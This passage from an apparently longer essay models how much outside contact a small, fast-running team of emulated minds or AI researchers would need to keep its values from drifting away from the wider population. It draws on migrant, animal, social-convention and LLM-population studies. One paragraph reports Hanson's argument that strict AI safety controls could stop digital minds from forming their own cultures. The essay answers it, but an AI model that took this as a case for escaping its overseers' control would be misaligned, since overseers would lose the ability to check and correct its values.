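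*Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) shows mathematically that the effect of F depends on how people's choices affect one another. When everyone gains from a practice that individuals are tempted to abandon, a high F helps it spread because those who keep to it mostly deal with each other. When people gain from doing different things, as in a division of labour, a high F can hinder them because each group has too many people of the same kind. Whether a given F is large or small therefore depends on the team's situation. A difference that would be harmless in a team that only proves theorems might be serious in one that advises governments.

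The value of F also isn't enough to identify its cause, because drift, conformity and different circumstances can all produce the same value, as several earlier calculations showed. Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Bridging theory and data*. If young people move more often than old people and also conform to a different degree, a simple comparison of populations will mix the effects of migration and conformity. They recommend that researchers simulate a study's data before collecting it, to check whether the data could answer the question.

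Comparing real teams would raise the same problem. Teams that seek more outside contact may also recruit people who conform less, so a low F in those teams could be due to recruitment, contact or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to assign levels of contact at random or follow each team over time.

### How quickly do migrants change?

Migrants offer more direct evidence of how fast people adopt the values around them. In *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (2016), Alex Mesoudi, Kesson Magid and Delwar Hussain surveyed 286 people in East London: migrants from Bangladesh, British-raised children of such migrants, and people from families without a recent history of migration. The second generation was about halfway between its parents' generation and the non-migrants in collectivism, the priority people give to their group over themselves, and in how much it attributed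 people's behaviour to their situation rather than their character. The two generations hardly differed in religiosity or contact with family.

Of the possible sources of these traits covered in the survey, exposure to mass media was the best predictor of individualism, while family contact helped to predict collectivism. These are only correlations, but they suggest that broadcasts can influence some values, despite the mixed results from simulations.

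Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli compared four generations of European immigrants' descendants in the United States on 26 attitudes to family, cooperation, morality, religion and government. Thirteen attitudes moved at least halfway towards American values between the first and second generations, and 23 had done so by the fourth. Attitudes related to trust changed more than family and moral values.

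The rate of change can differ just as much between customs within a small community. Among Tongan Americans born in the United States, the rate in one estimate was about zero for the adoption of children by siblings and 0.87 for the ranking of family lines, where 1 would be a complete switch to local practice.

People who migrate as adults change less than their children do, and values acquired in childhood seem to last. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* found no clear case of complete change within the first generation among the traits it reviewed. For example, non-Western migrants to Denmark, Norway and Sweden remained much less trusting than the people around them.

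This bears on the length of a cultural generation, which the models leave open. Suppose everyone around a migrant family holds the local view, and family members update their views at random times. If they have moved halfway to the local view after 25 years, a cultural generation lasts about 36 years. An isolated team of ten running a hundred times faster than the mainland would then complete fewer than three generations in a calendar year and reach an F of about 0.25. If a generation lasted one year instead, its F would be almost 1. These are our own calculations, and the F values assume that everyone on the team copies at the same time.

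The estimate of 36 years is rough and could be too high or too low. Migrant families also hear from relatives and friends who hold the old view, so people may be renewing their opinions more often than the estimate implies. But the second generation grew up in the new country, while a team of adults or emulated adults won't go through childhood again, so its deepest values might change even more slowly.

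Comparisons between generations have other weaknesses. People who choose to migrate may already differ from those who stay, and values in both countries change in the meantime. Surveys also record the values people hold without showing whom they copied them from.

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) reviews research in which most migrants keep parts of their heritage while adopting parts of the local culture. The models allow each person only one answer to a question, so they may overestimate how much a person loses by learning from someone new. A team member could follow the team's customs at work and still understand, or privately prefer, those of the mainland.

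Kunst and Mesoudi also distinguish people who settle permanently from those who stay for a while to study or work. Temporary residents have less reason to adapt, and experts whom employers are eager to keep may feel less pressure to conform. Short-term visitors to a fast team might therefore keep their outside views better than permanent recruits, but teammates would also have less time to learn from them. Most research has examined how minorities change and neglected how the majority changes in response, which is what a team that hosts visitors would most need to know.

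### Animals that change groups

In 2015 Lucy Aplin and colleagues reported an experiment with wild great tits near Oxford. They taught two birds from each of several local populations to open a puzzle box by sliding its door either left or right, then released them. Both directions gave the same reward. The habit spread to about three-quarters of the birds on average, and each population mostly kept the direction its first two birds had learned. The preference persisted into a second year even though many birds had died or moved away.

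Ten of the fourteen birds that moved between populations with opposite habits switched to the local habit. In terms of the one-migrant rule, most of these migrants stopped being a source of outside behaviour soon after they arrived.

Vervet monkeys changed even more readily. In an experiment published in 2013, Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten gave four wild groups in South Africa trays of pink and blue maize and made one colour taste bitter. Two groups learned to avoid pink and two to avoid blue. Months later, when both colours tasted fine, the monkeys still preferred the colour they were used to. All but one of 27 infants ate the same colour as their mothers.

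Ten males then moved to groups with the opposite preference. Nine adopted the local colour, although they had learned from experience that it was bitter. The exception was a male who took the top rank in his new group. At that rate, a group would need ten newcomers, on average, to gain one who keeps his old habit (own calculation).

A later experiment suggests that newcomers' readiness to switch depends on the circumstances. Michael Chimento, Gustavo Alarcón-Nieto and Lucy Aplin exchanged great tits between captive groups that preferred opposite solutions to a puzzle. The newcomers paid most attention to the residents' rewards when their new surroundings looked different and the better solution had changed. Otherwise they relied more on their own experience. Visitors to a fast team would find their surroundings very unfamiliar, which may make them more willing to assume the team knows best.

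The birds and monkeys were choosing between equally good ways of getting food. People may hold on to a moral view much longer than a monkey keeps a preference for one kind of maize.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention?

People who refuse to adapt can change the whole group. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli recruited 194 people for ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a photograph of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. No one could see the whole group's choices, but each group soon settled on a single name.

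The researchers then added dissenters, who were told to always use the same new name. Dissenters made up about 15 to 35 per cent of a group. The established name survived when they were less than a quarter of the group, but most of the others switched once the share was a quarter or more. In one case, a single additional dissenter made the difference.

The threshold depends on how people learn. In a 2011 model by Jierui Xie, Sameet Sreenivasan, Gyorgy Korniss and colleagues, people accept both answers for a time before they switch, and about 10 per cent of the population is enough to change the majority's view. The experiment's 25 per cent falls between two thresholds from the models of conformity. In those models, an established local view gives way when outsiders supply 11 per cent of copying, if full conformists consult three people, but the threshold rises to 50 per cent if they can see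 everyone.

This kind of threshold is a share of the group, so the number of dissenters needed grows with the group's size. A team of ten would need three, and an organisation of a thousand would need 250. The one-migrant rule, by contrast, requires the same number for both.

Dissenters could also be outside contacts whom members consult as often as they consult each other. For a team of ten, three such contacts would make up 23 per cent of the enlarged group, and four would make up 29 per cent. If members copied everyone equally, the team would take about three views per generation from four outsiders (own calculations). All four would also have to support the same alternative. Outsiders who reflected a divided mainland would disagree with each other and might never reach the threshold, even if there were many more of them.

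The participants had no prior attachment to the names and earned money only by agreeing. A convention that people regard as a moral duty, or that their work depends on, could take a much larger minority to overturn. The experiment shows that a group can appear unaffected by dissent until a small increase in the number of dissenters changes almost everyone's behaviour.

Language models produce similar results. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model. They tested four models from Meta and Anthropic, now several generations old. In each round, two copies each chose a letter from a list and scored points if their choices matched. Each copy could see only its own recent rounds, yet the groups settled on a shared letter.

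Some letters won much more often than others, even when a single copy of the model with no record of earlier rounds showed no preference between them, so the bias arose from the interaction. Many isolated groups of the same model could therefore end up with the same convention and have a low F, as groups with the same directional bias do.

Committed dissenters could also overturn the models' conventions. The share of dissenters needed varied widely between models and was higher when the group's bias favoured the established letter. We cannot assume that any single percentage, including the 25 per cent found with people, applies to a team of AI systems or emulated minds.

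### Has anyone varied a small group's contact?

No published experiment, with people or with language models, appears to have varied a small group's contact with a large outside population and measured how far the group's values diverged. Several studies come close to testing parts of this.

In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell studied how long a small group keeps an artificial norm when outsiders gradually replace its members. People in groups of two to four sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but a stationary light seems to move in the dark, and people on their own usually estimated about four inches. The groups began with confederates of the researchers, who estimated about fifteen inches. After each round of estimates, one person left and a newcomer arrived. Traces of the high estimates lasted four or five rounds after the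 last confederate had left, by which time nobody in the group had met a confederate. The estimates then returned to normal. Each newcomer had adopted part of the group's norm but also brought a little of their own judgement.

This supports the idea that a steady flow of outsiders can bring a small group back after it has diverged. It is a favourable case, however, because every newcomer could look at the light for themselves, while a newcomer to a team has no comparable way to check a moral view.

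In an experiment published in 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd varied contact within groups by comparing groups of six people who could all learn from each other with groups of six who were only partly connected. As the models predict, the partly connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions to a technical problem, which made them more likely to find the best ones. But the experiment had no larger outside population, and its participants were solving a puzzle with better and worse answers.

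Jonathan Harrington, Michele Gubian, Mary Stevens and Florian Schiel recorded eleven people before and during an isolated winter at an Antarctic research station. Over several months, the members' pronunciation of some vowels became more alike, and one vowel moved in a direction that their original accents did not explain. The changes were so small that only acoustic measurements could detect them. The study shows that a team-sized group can begin to develop its own culture within months, but it provides little evidence about values, because it covered only one group and accents change without anyone deciding to change them.

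The missing experiment would be easy to run with groups of language models. Researchers could form many teams of ten, give each a different share of contact with a much larger population, and track their answers to unrelated questions that divide that population evenly. With equal influence and no bias, F should settle at about 0.71 when the contact share is 2 per cent, 0.30 at 10 per cent and 0.11 at 25 per cent. Forty questions would be enough to estimate one team's F with a standard error of about 0.05 when F is near 0.30 (own calculations; the standard error uses the large-group approximation).

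Researchers would also need to record each team's average position, because teams built from the same model may all move in the same direction, and to count how often members adopted an outsider's answer as well as how often they heard one.

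## How much contact would a fast-running team need?

A fast team's outside contact would have to come from ordinary people, who talk and think at ordinary speed. In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cannell (2011) argues that this mismatch alone could split a culture, because cultures diverge whenever people produce new ideas faster than they can pass them on to distant groups.

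### Does speed divide cultures?

Cannell compares communication delays with the pace of thought, taking a nerve cell's basic cycle as one millisecond. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion cycles, and languages and cultures diverged. A signal now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge as a result. To a mind running a million times faster, the same signal would seem to take about three days, a delay comparable to those before the telegraph. The fastest connections would also seem to carry data as slowly as an old modem.

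The historical part of the argument is doubtful, because the World Values Survey found that countries' values moved further apart over forty years in which communication kept getting cheaper.

For a team running a hundred times faster than the people it writes to, waiting for people to reply is a bigger problem than network delay. A network delay of 250 milliseconds feels like 25 seconds, which is awkward in conversation but harmless in a letter. Waiting a day for a reply feels like waiting a hundred days, about as long as people once waited for a messenger.

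Several readers of Cannell's essay replied that delay matters less than he suggests. One argued that a month's wait was a minor drawback of human messengers compared with their cost and how little they could carry. Another expected distant minds to send longer messages, as people once did in letters. Cannell answered that both long delays and limited bandwidth contribute to divergence.

The formula for F favours the readers on drift, because it includes the share of copying from outsiders but not the delay. An outsider's opinion that arrives a hundred subjective days late counteracts drift as well as a fresh one, since the outside world has aged by only a day. Delay harms arguments more, because ten replies at a hundred subjective days each take 2.7 subjective years (own calculation), and the team may have settled the question by then.

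Robin Hanson sees no reason to expect the cultures of digital minds to drift at a very different rate from ours, relative to their faster overall pace of change. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, published on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that they would inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. But he expects stronger selection between their cultures. Employers could copy workers so easily that wages would fall to subsistence, and poverty, disease or war could then eliminate groups with harmful norms.

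The models support Hanson's view as long as the contact share stays the same, because F then depends on the number of generations, not on how quickly they pass. In a world full of fast minds, they could supply one another with contact, but a single fast team doesn't have that option. Its members' listening time grows with their speed, while ordinary people still have the same number of hours to talk to them.

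Hanson also questions whether digital minds should stay culturally close to humans. He thinks human norms are already drifting harmfully, with falling fertility as one consequence. He would accept digital minds' values changing about as much as human values would have changed without them, even if the change came sooner. He considers it a neglected downside of AI safety that strict controls could prevent digital minds from forming healthier cultures.

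This argument is stronger for a civilisation than for a team of ten. People who appoint a small team to do safety research for everyone else need to know what its members value while they work, so they may reasonably want more contact with the team than they would demand of a whole society.

### What do people expect of emulated teams?

Hopes for emulated researchers rest mostly on the values they would start with. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on a meeting of about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley, where a working group described emulations as potentially "aligned by default". In a separate talk, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford agreed that a successful emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them. Using evolutionary theory, she argued that drift in those values depends on the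 environment, which people can shape. She urged researchers to consider what would lead emulations to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* offers the more modest reassurance that human minds usually fail in human ways and that we roughly know the signs. That should help people notice a malfunctioning emulation. It helps less with a healthy team whose opinions have changed over a subjective century, because its members may show none of those signs.

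Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by emulations, predicts that newly copied teams will quickly develop distinct cultures. In the largest labour markets, he expects employers to create and retire each team as a unit, with members socialising mostly among themselves. He puts the typical speed at about a thousand times human speed. In the chapter *Variations*, he says the first emulations would run at close to human speed, and most would later move to within a factor of four of the typical speed.

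Speed estimates from 2026 are far lower. By these estimates, one human emulation would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and could run at up to about five times human speed. Ten times looks unlikely with current hardware. Emulations would probably arrive a year or more after AI that can do the same research more cheaply, so they may come too late to help make that AI safe.

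At a fivefold speed-up, an isolated team of ten would take about 16 calendar months to reach an F of 0.5 (own calculation). That leaves much more time to notice a problem and respond. But the first emulations could also diverge if engineers make small errors in the rules for how synapses change. An emulation might then think coherently but learn and feel differently from the original person, much as someone might on long-term medication. Contact with outsiders would not correct this kind of divergence, because its cause isn't cultural.

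The rest of the calculations use the same hundredfold speed-up, partly because the results scale easily to other speeds. They also apply to any other kind of fast team whose members learn from one another.

### What share of contact would the team need?

Suppose the team has ten equally influential members who all renew a view at the same time, once per subjective year, and favour no answer. At a hundredfold speed-up, a cultural generation lasts 3.65 calendar days. Without outside contact, F reaches 0.5 in 24 calendar days.

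The table gives the contact needed to hold F at three levels discussed earlier: 0.2, which one migrant per generation produces for paired genes; 0.08, the average between neighbouring countries; and 0.01, at the low end for ethnic groups that share a country.

| Target F | Contact share (m) | Outside adoptions per generation | Outside adoptions per calendar year | Typical distance from an evenly split mainland |
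|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.155 | 1.5 | 155 | 26 points |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 320 | 21 points |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 700 | 17 points |

(Own calculations from the exact formula for F. The distances are standard deviations. For ten randomly chosen outsiders, the figure is 16 points.)

These adoptions are for a single question. To reach the loosest target, each member must adopt an outsider's view on it about once every six and a half subjective years, which sounds easy. To reach the strictest target, members must copy outsiders more than twice as often as they copy each other. They would then hardly have a culture of their own, which may defeat the purpose of putting them in a team.

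### One outsider talking to one member

The simplest arrangement is for each outsider to talk to one member at a time. Suppose that members copy people in proportion to how long they listen to them, and that an outsider talks for as many hours a day as a member listens. In one calendar day, ten members each live a hundred days, so together they have a thousand days' worth of listening to fill. One outsider fills one of them. With H outsiders, a team of N members and a speed-up of S, the contact share is therefore

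m = H/(NS)

One outside adoption per generation means Nm = 1, so H = S. A team running a hundred times faster needs a hundred outsiders to maintain that rate, whether it has ten members or a thousand. For the three targets in the table, the team of ten needs about 155, 320 and 700 outsiders (own derivation and calculations).

None of this contact could be live conversation while the team runs at full speed. Someone speaking 150 words a minute would seem to a member to say one word every 40 seconds. The outsiders would have to send recordings or text, which members could play or read at their own pace.

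The loosest target takes 39 outsiders instead of 155 if members listen to other people for only two hours per subjective day and outsiders record for eight hours per calendar day. Each outsider then fills four subjective days' worth of listening.

Outsiders would take up even less of the team's time if they talked only about values. Colleagues talk mostly about work, but only the outsiders' share of the talk about values matters here. If only 5 per cent of what members hear concerns values, eight such outsiders could meet the loosest target while taking up less than 1 per cent of the team's total listening time (own calculations, with equal listening and talking hours). Members may, however, come to regard these messages as lectures and stop taking them seriously. People also absorb many values from stories, jokes and everyday decisions, which a message about values would leave out.

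### Slowing down to talk

Members could have real conversations with outsiders if they slowed to human speed while talking. Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed temporarily. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that those who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed all the time.

The cost is that slow time uses up the calendar. If members spend a share m of their subjective time talking at human speed and the rest at speed-up S, then their average speed-up is

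1/[m + (1 − m)/S]

If a team must spend a share m of its experienced time talking to outsiders at human speed, its average speed cannot exceed 1/m times human speed, however fast it runs between conversations. For the loosest target, that limit is 6.5. A team that runs at a hundred times human speed between conversations would average 6.1 and spend 95 per cent of each calendar day talking to outsiders.

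That calculation assumes members are always talking. If they talk for only two hours per subjective day, only the part spent with outsiders has to be slow. The average speed-up is then 44 for the loosest target, 28 for the middle one and 15 for the strictest (own calculations). The team still loses more than half its speed, but its members can ask questions and hear objections straight away.

Members would probably have to slow down together. If one of them takes an hour-long call alone, the other nine live through more than four days during it. A member who spent a week with family outside would miss nearly two years of the team's life. Members who kept up their outside contacts could easily lose influence, and whatever they learned outside would then spread less.

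A commenter on Overcoming Bias proposed that a separate process could talk to outsiders at human speed while the rest of the mind kept working. The team wouldn't have to slow down, but it would need as many outsiders as before, because each would still produce only a day's worth of talk per day.

Intermediaries could reduce the number of ordinary people involved. *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next. If ten ordinary people talk to ten intermediaries running at ten times human speed, a tenth of the team's speed, and the intermediaries talk to the team, both groups have one outside adoption per generation. F in the team is then 0.56, compared with 0.83 if the same ten people talk to the team directly and 0.30 if a hundred people do (own calculations, treating the intermediaries' views as fixed from the team's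 point of view). The relay allows more divergence than direct contact with a hundred people because some divergence arises at each stage.

### Recordings and shared messages

The world already has a large supply of recorded opinion that the team can absorb at full speed. A member who reads for two hours per subjective day at 250 words a minute gets through about 1.1 billion words per calendar year. If 15.5 per cent of that reading were outside material, it would come to about 1,900 books of 90,000 words each calendar year (own calculation).

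Recordings also go out of date slowly. Cannell suggested that fast minds would copy most of the internet to a local store to avoid delays. After one calendar year, that store would seem a century old to the team, but the outside world would have changed by only a year. If public approval of some practice moved by one point in that year, the store would be off by one point, far less than the 26 points the loosest target allows.

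Because the team chooses its recordings, it may hear too few opposing views. Suppose all its members agree on a question that divides outsiders evenly, and three in four of the recordings they choose support their view. Doing 40 per cent of their listening from these recordings would then expose them to no more opposing views than doing 20 per cent from recordings picked at random (own calculation). Someone outside the team could choose the recordings instead, or they could be picked at random. But members still couldn't get a reply from a recording when they found a flaw in it, and no recording would cover questions that the team was the first to raise.

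Outsiders could also record messages for the whole team. An hour's talk would reach ten listeners instead of one, so the team would need a tenth as many outsiders for the same contact share. But several members may adopt the same person's view, which makes them more alike. With this effect included, a panel of 20 fixed outsiders is enough for an F of 0.2, 40 for 0.08, and 100 for 0.01 (own calculations, for outsiders picked at random who keep the same views all year).

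A panel of one speaker doesn't work, because F would never fall below 0.24, even if the speaker could fill any share of the team's listening time and a new speaker took over every generation. F reaches that minimum when the speaker supplies about a quarter of what members copy. With more contact, F rises again because the members increasingly share the speaker's opinions. With two speakers per generation, the minimum is 0.17 (own calculations).

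### Visitors and replacements

If outsiders could also become emulations, they could join the team and run at its speed. Three visitors at a time would bring F below 0.2 if members copied them as often as they copied each other, and if three new visitors replaced them every subjective year. An F of 0.08 would require eight visitors at a time, and the strictest target would require 91, far more than the number of team members (own calculations).

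The three visitors have to be different people each time. Restarting saved copies of the same three would be easier, but each copy would arrive with the same opinions as the last, raising F from 0.16 to 0.42 (own calculation). Even the loosest target therefore requires about 300 emulated volunteers per calendar year, each living through one subjective year in less than four days.

The team could also replace its members with outsiders. For an F of 0.2, new outsiders would have to take over about 155 places per calendar year. Each member would then stay for an average of 6.5 subjective years, which would seem like ordinary staff turnover to the team but is only 24 calendar days. This calculation assumes that teammates copy newcomers as readily as anyone else, but the experiments with birds and monkeys suggest that newcomers are more likely to adopt the local habit.

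In 2010 Carl Shulman proposed a way to limit drift without bringing in new people. He noted that copies of an emulation might change their values through experience, and suggested that they could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time. A fresh copy of the same saved state would then replace each one, "preventing ideological drift", according to a passage Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias.

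If the ten start as strangers, a reset every two subjective years, or about once a calendar week, keeps F below 0.2 without any outside contact. Very short assignments allow hardly any drift, since F is only about 0.002 after one subjective week (own calculations). Resets suit a well-defined problem, such as checking a proof, better than a long inquiry into ethics, in which members are supposed to develop their views.

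Each reset also erases what members have learned, except what they write down, and their notes could pass on the old team's values along with its results. A reset restores only the views the ten began with, so it can't correct any that were unrepresentative of the mainland from the start. Many people would object to deleting the copies, even if the copies had agreed to it. The team could instead move old copies to very slow hardware, which should cost little, since Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed.

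The table compares the main options.

| Way of supplying contact | F of 0.2 | F of 0.08 | F of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who each talk to one member | 155 people | 320 people | 700 people |
| Fixed outsiders who each address all ten members | 20 people | 40 people | 100 people |
| Visitors at the team's speed, new ones each generation | 3 at a time | 8 at a time | 91 at a time |
| Replacing members with outsiders | 155 a year | 320 a year | 700 a year |
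| Slowing down, members always in conversation | average speed-up of 6 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Slowing down, two hours of conversation a day | average speed-up of 44 | 28 | 15 |

(Own calculations for a team of ten at a hundredfold speed-up, with equal influence and no favoured answer. The first two rows assume that outsiders talk for as many hours a day as members listen.)

Of the options that don't require emulating anyone else, messages to the whole team take the fewest resources. Their main weakness is that members can't question the senders, but adding some slow conversation would let them do so.

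Cost is unlikely to prevent a team from getting enough contact. At the 2026 estimates, running ten emulations at five times human speed would cost about $400,000 an hour. The loosest target would take eight outsiders talking to one member each. Paying each outsider $200 an hour would add 0.4 per cent to the cost (own calculation). It would be harder to find outsiders who resemble the mainland and to get the team to listen to them.

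### If the team's situation favours different values

So far, contact has only had to offset random change. Suppose the team's circumstances also push its average position on some value by half a point per generation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between the team and the mainland then settles at the push divided by the contact share. At a share of 0.155, which holds F at 0.2, the gap is 3.2 points. Limiting it to 2 points requires a share of 0.25, or 250 outsiders who each talk to one member.

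If the push is four times as strong, the gap at a share of 0.155 is 13 points. To keep it to 2 points, members would have to copy only outsiders. It would then make more sense to change the cause of the push, for instance by changing how the team rewards its members. This fits Avramidou's emphasis on shaping the environment.

A push also removes the rule's advantage for larger teams. A team of a hundred needs about 195 outsiders to hold F at 0.2, only slightly more than a team of ten. But it needs 2,500 to limit the gap from the half-point push to 2 points, ten times as many as the team of ten (own calculations).

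### If members conform or discount outsiders

Strong conformity roughly doubles the contact needed. If members consult three others and always follow the majority (D = 1) on a question that divides outsiders evenly, holding F at 0.2 takes a contact share of about 0.32 (own calculation for a team of ten, tracking the probability of every possible split).

That share would also undo a switch to a view that nobody outside holds, unless every member followed the majority of the whole team.

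Members might also give outsiders less weight than teammates, and speed makes this more likely. Overcoming Bias predicts that faster emulations would win more arguments, fill the top management posts and have higher status. If members give an outsider's view a quarter of the weight of a teammate's, 42 per cent of what they hear has to come from outside for an effective share of 0.155, which takes about 425 outsiders.

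If members instead give an outsider four times as much weight as a teammate, 44 outsiders are enough (own calculations). Choosing outsiders the team respects could therefore take less effort than recruiting more of them, although respected outsiders are less likely to be a random sample of the mainland.

### Which assumption matters most?

The final table shows the effect of changing one assumption in the example at a time. The team's speed has the largest effect, and the number of outsiders needed is directly proportional to it. How outsiders use their time has the next largest effect. Talking only about values or addressing everyone at once cuts the number by a factor of eight or more. Among the factors organisers can't easily choose, the strength of any push and the weight members give to outsiders have the largest effects. Unequal influence, conformity and the order in which members change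 their minds each roughly double the number needed.

The length of a cultural generation is uncertain, but it changes how much contact the team needs only if the mission ends before F has settled.

| Change to the example | Contact share needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|
| The team runs 5 times faster, not 100 | 0.155 | 8 |
| Outsiders talk only about values, which are 5% of what members hear | 0.155 on values | 8 |
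| Each outsider addresses all ten members | 0.20 | 20 |
| An outsider's view has four times a teammate's weight | 0.04 | 44 |
| A generation lasts 36 subjective years and the mission one calendar year | 0.06 | 64 |
| **No change** | **0.155** | **155** |
| The team has 100 members | 0.02 | 195 |
| A push of half a point per generation, with a gap of at most 2 points | 0.25 | 250 |
| Members change their minds one at a time | 0.31 | 310 |
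| A leader supplies half of what members copy from the team | 0.31 | 310 |
| Members always follow the majority of three others | 0.32 | 315 |
| An outsider's view has a quarter of a teammate's weight | 0.42 | 425 |
| A push of 2 points per generation, with a gap of at most 2 points | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| The team runs 1,000 times faster | 0.155 | 1,550 |

(Own calculations. The unchanged example is a team of ten equals at a hundredfold speed-up, with a cultural generation of one subjective year, a target F of 0.2 and outsiders who each talk to one member. The two rows with a push use the size of the gap as the target instead of F.)
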